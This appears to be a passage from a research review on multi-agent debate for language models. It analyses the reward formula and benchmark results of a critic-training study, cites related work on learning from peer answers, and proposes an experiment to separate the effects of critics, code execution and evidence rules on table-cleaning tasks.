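Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained critics specifically to correct generators. They started with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and trained three generators and three critics on maths problems. Each critic read the generators' solutions and wrote its own answer. Apart from a small bonus for brevity, its training signal was

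2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × (share of generators that were right)

Subtracting the generators' accuracy from the critic's score doesn't give the critic a different goal from being right. That accuracy is fixed for each question before the critic trains, so subtracting it changes the score of every answer to that question by the same amount, and a right answer always scores 2 more than a wrong one. A critic gets 2 if it is right when every generator is wrong, and −2 if it is wrong when every generator is right, but it has no extra incentive to correct wrong answers or preserve right ones. The formula can still change how steady the training is and how much weight each question gets.

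The results fit this reading. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 41.9%, compared with 39.9% when untrained copies filled the same roles. With critics trained using an ordinary signal, it was 41.1%, which is not significantly different from 41.9% (p = 0.095). Most of the measured gain, 1.2 of the 2 points, therefore came from training in general.

Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often critics corrected the generators' consensus. This happened on 19.6% of questions with their trained model, the highest rate of any model they tested. The rate was 18.5% for the untrained model and 19.3% for Open-RS2, a version of it fine-tuned by others, despite Open-RS2's lower overall accuracy of 39.4%. Weaker generators leave more errors to correct, and the paper doesn't report how many right answers the critics turned into wrong ones. It also doesn't compare the debate, which used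 about 33,800 tokens per question, with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

Training the model that receives criticism has produced larger gains. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared models that had read their peers' answers during training with models that hadn't. In one of eight cases, an 8-billion-parameter model working on harder maths problems, reading peer answers in training raised average accuracy after debate from 51.5% to 57.8% and the accuracy of the vote after debate from 57.2% to 60.8%. The vote improved in six of the eight cases. These results and the gains in *Learning from Self-Debate*, which trains models to choose between conflicting solutions, are good evidence that developers can improve how models use criticism. Both studies used maths problems, where an answer key makes it easy to reward the right response.

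### An experiment to separate the remedies

Parmar and colleagues changed who does the checking, whether the checker can run code, and whether objections need evidence. Testing every combination of these three changes would take eight versions, including one where the model checks itself under the evidence rule. All eight should have the same number of revisions and a similar token budget. A ninth version, with no critic, could use an ordinary program to delete steps that refer to nonexistent columns. If it scored as well as the version with all three changes, the gain on the current measure would not require debate.

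The researchers could study the generator separately by replaying objections:

1. Save the generator's first draft for each table.
2. Collect objections to it, and use the clean table to mark each one as sound or unsound.
3. Give the same objections to a generator with the evidence rule and one without it.
4. Record how often each accepts sound and unsound objections, and whether the cleaned table improves.
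5. Repeat with invented evidence attached to some of the unsound objections.

Because the objections stay the same, any difference must come from the generator. Running the critics on the same saved drafts would give their error-detection and false-alarm rates. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in a paired comparison takes about 200 tables, more than twice as many as in the original test.

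The same versions should also run on tasks with missing values, with and without evidence elsewhere in the table. Without evidence, a generator that follows the rule strictly should reject every objection and keep its first answer. Debate would then neither harm nor improve the answers on those tasks.
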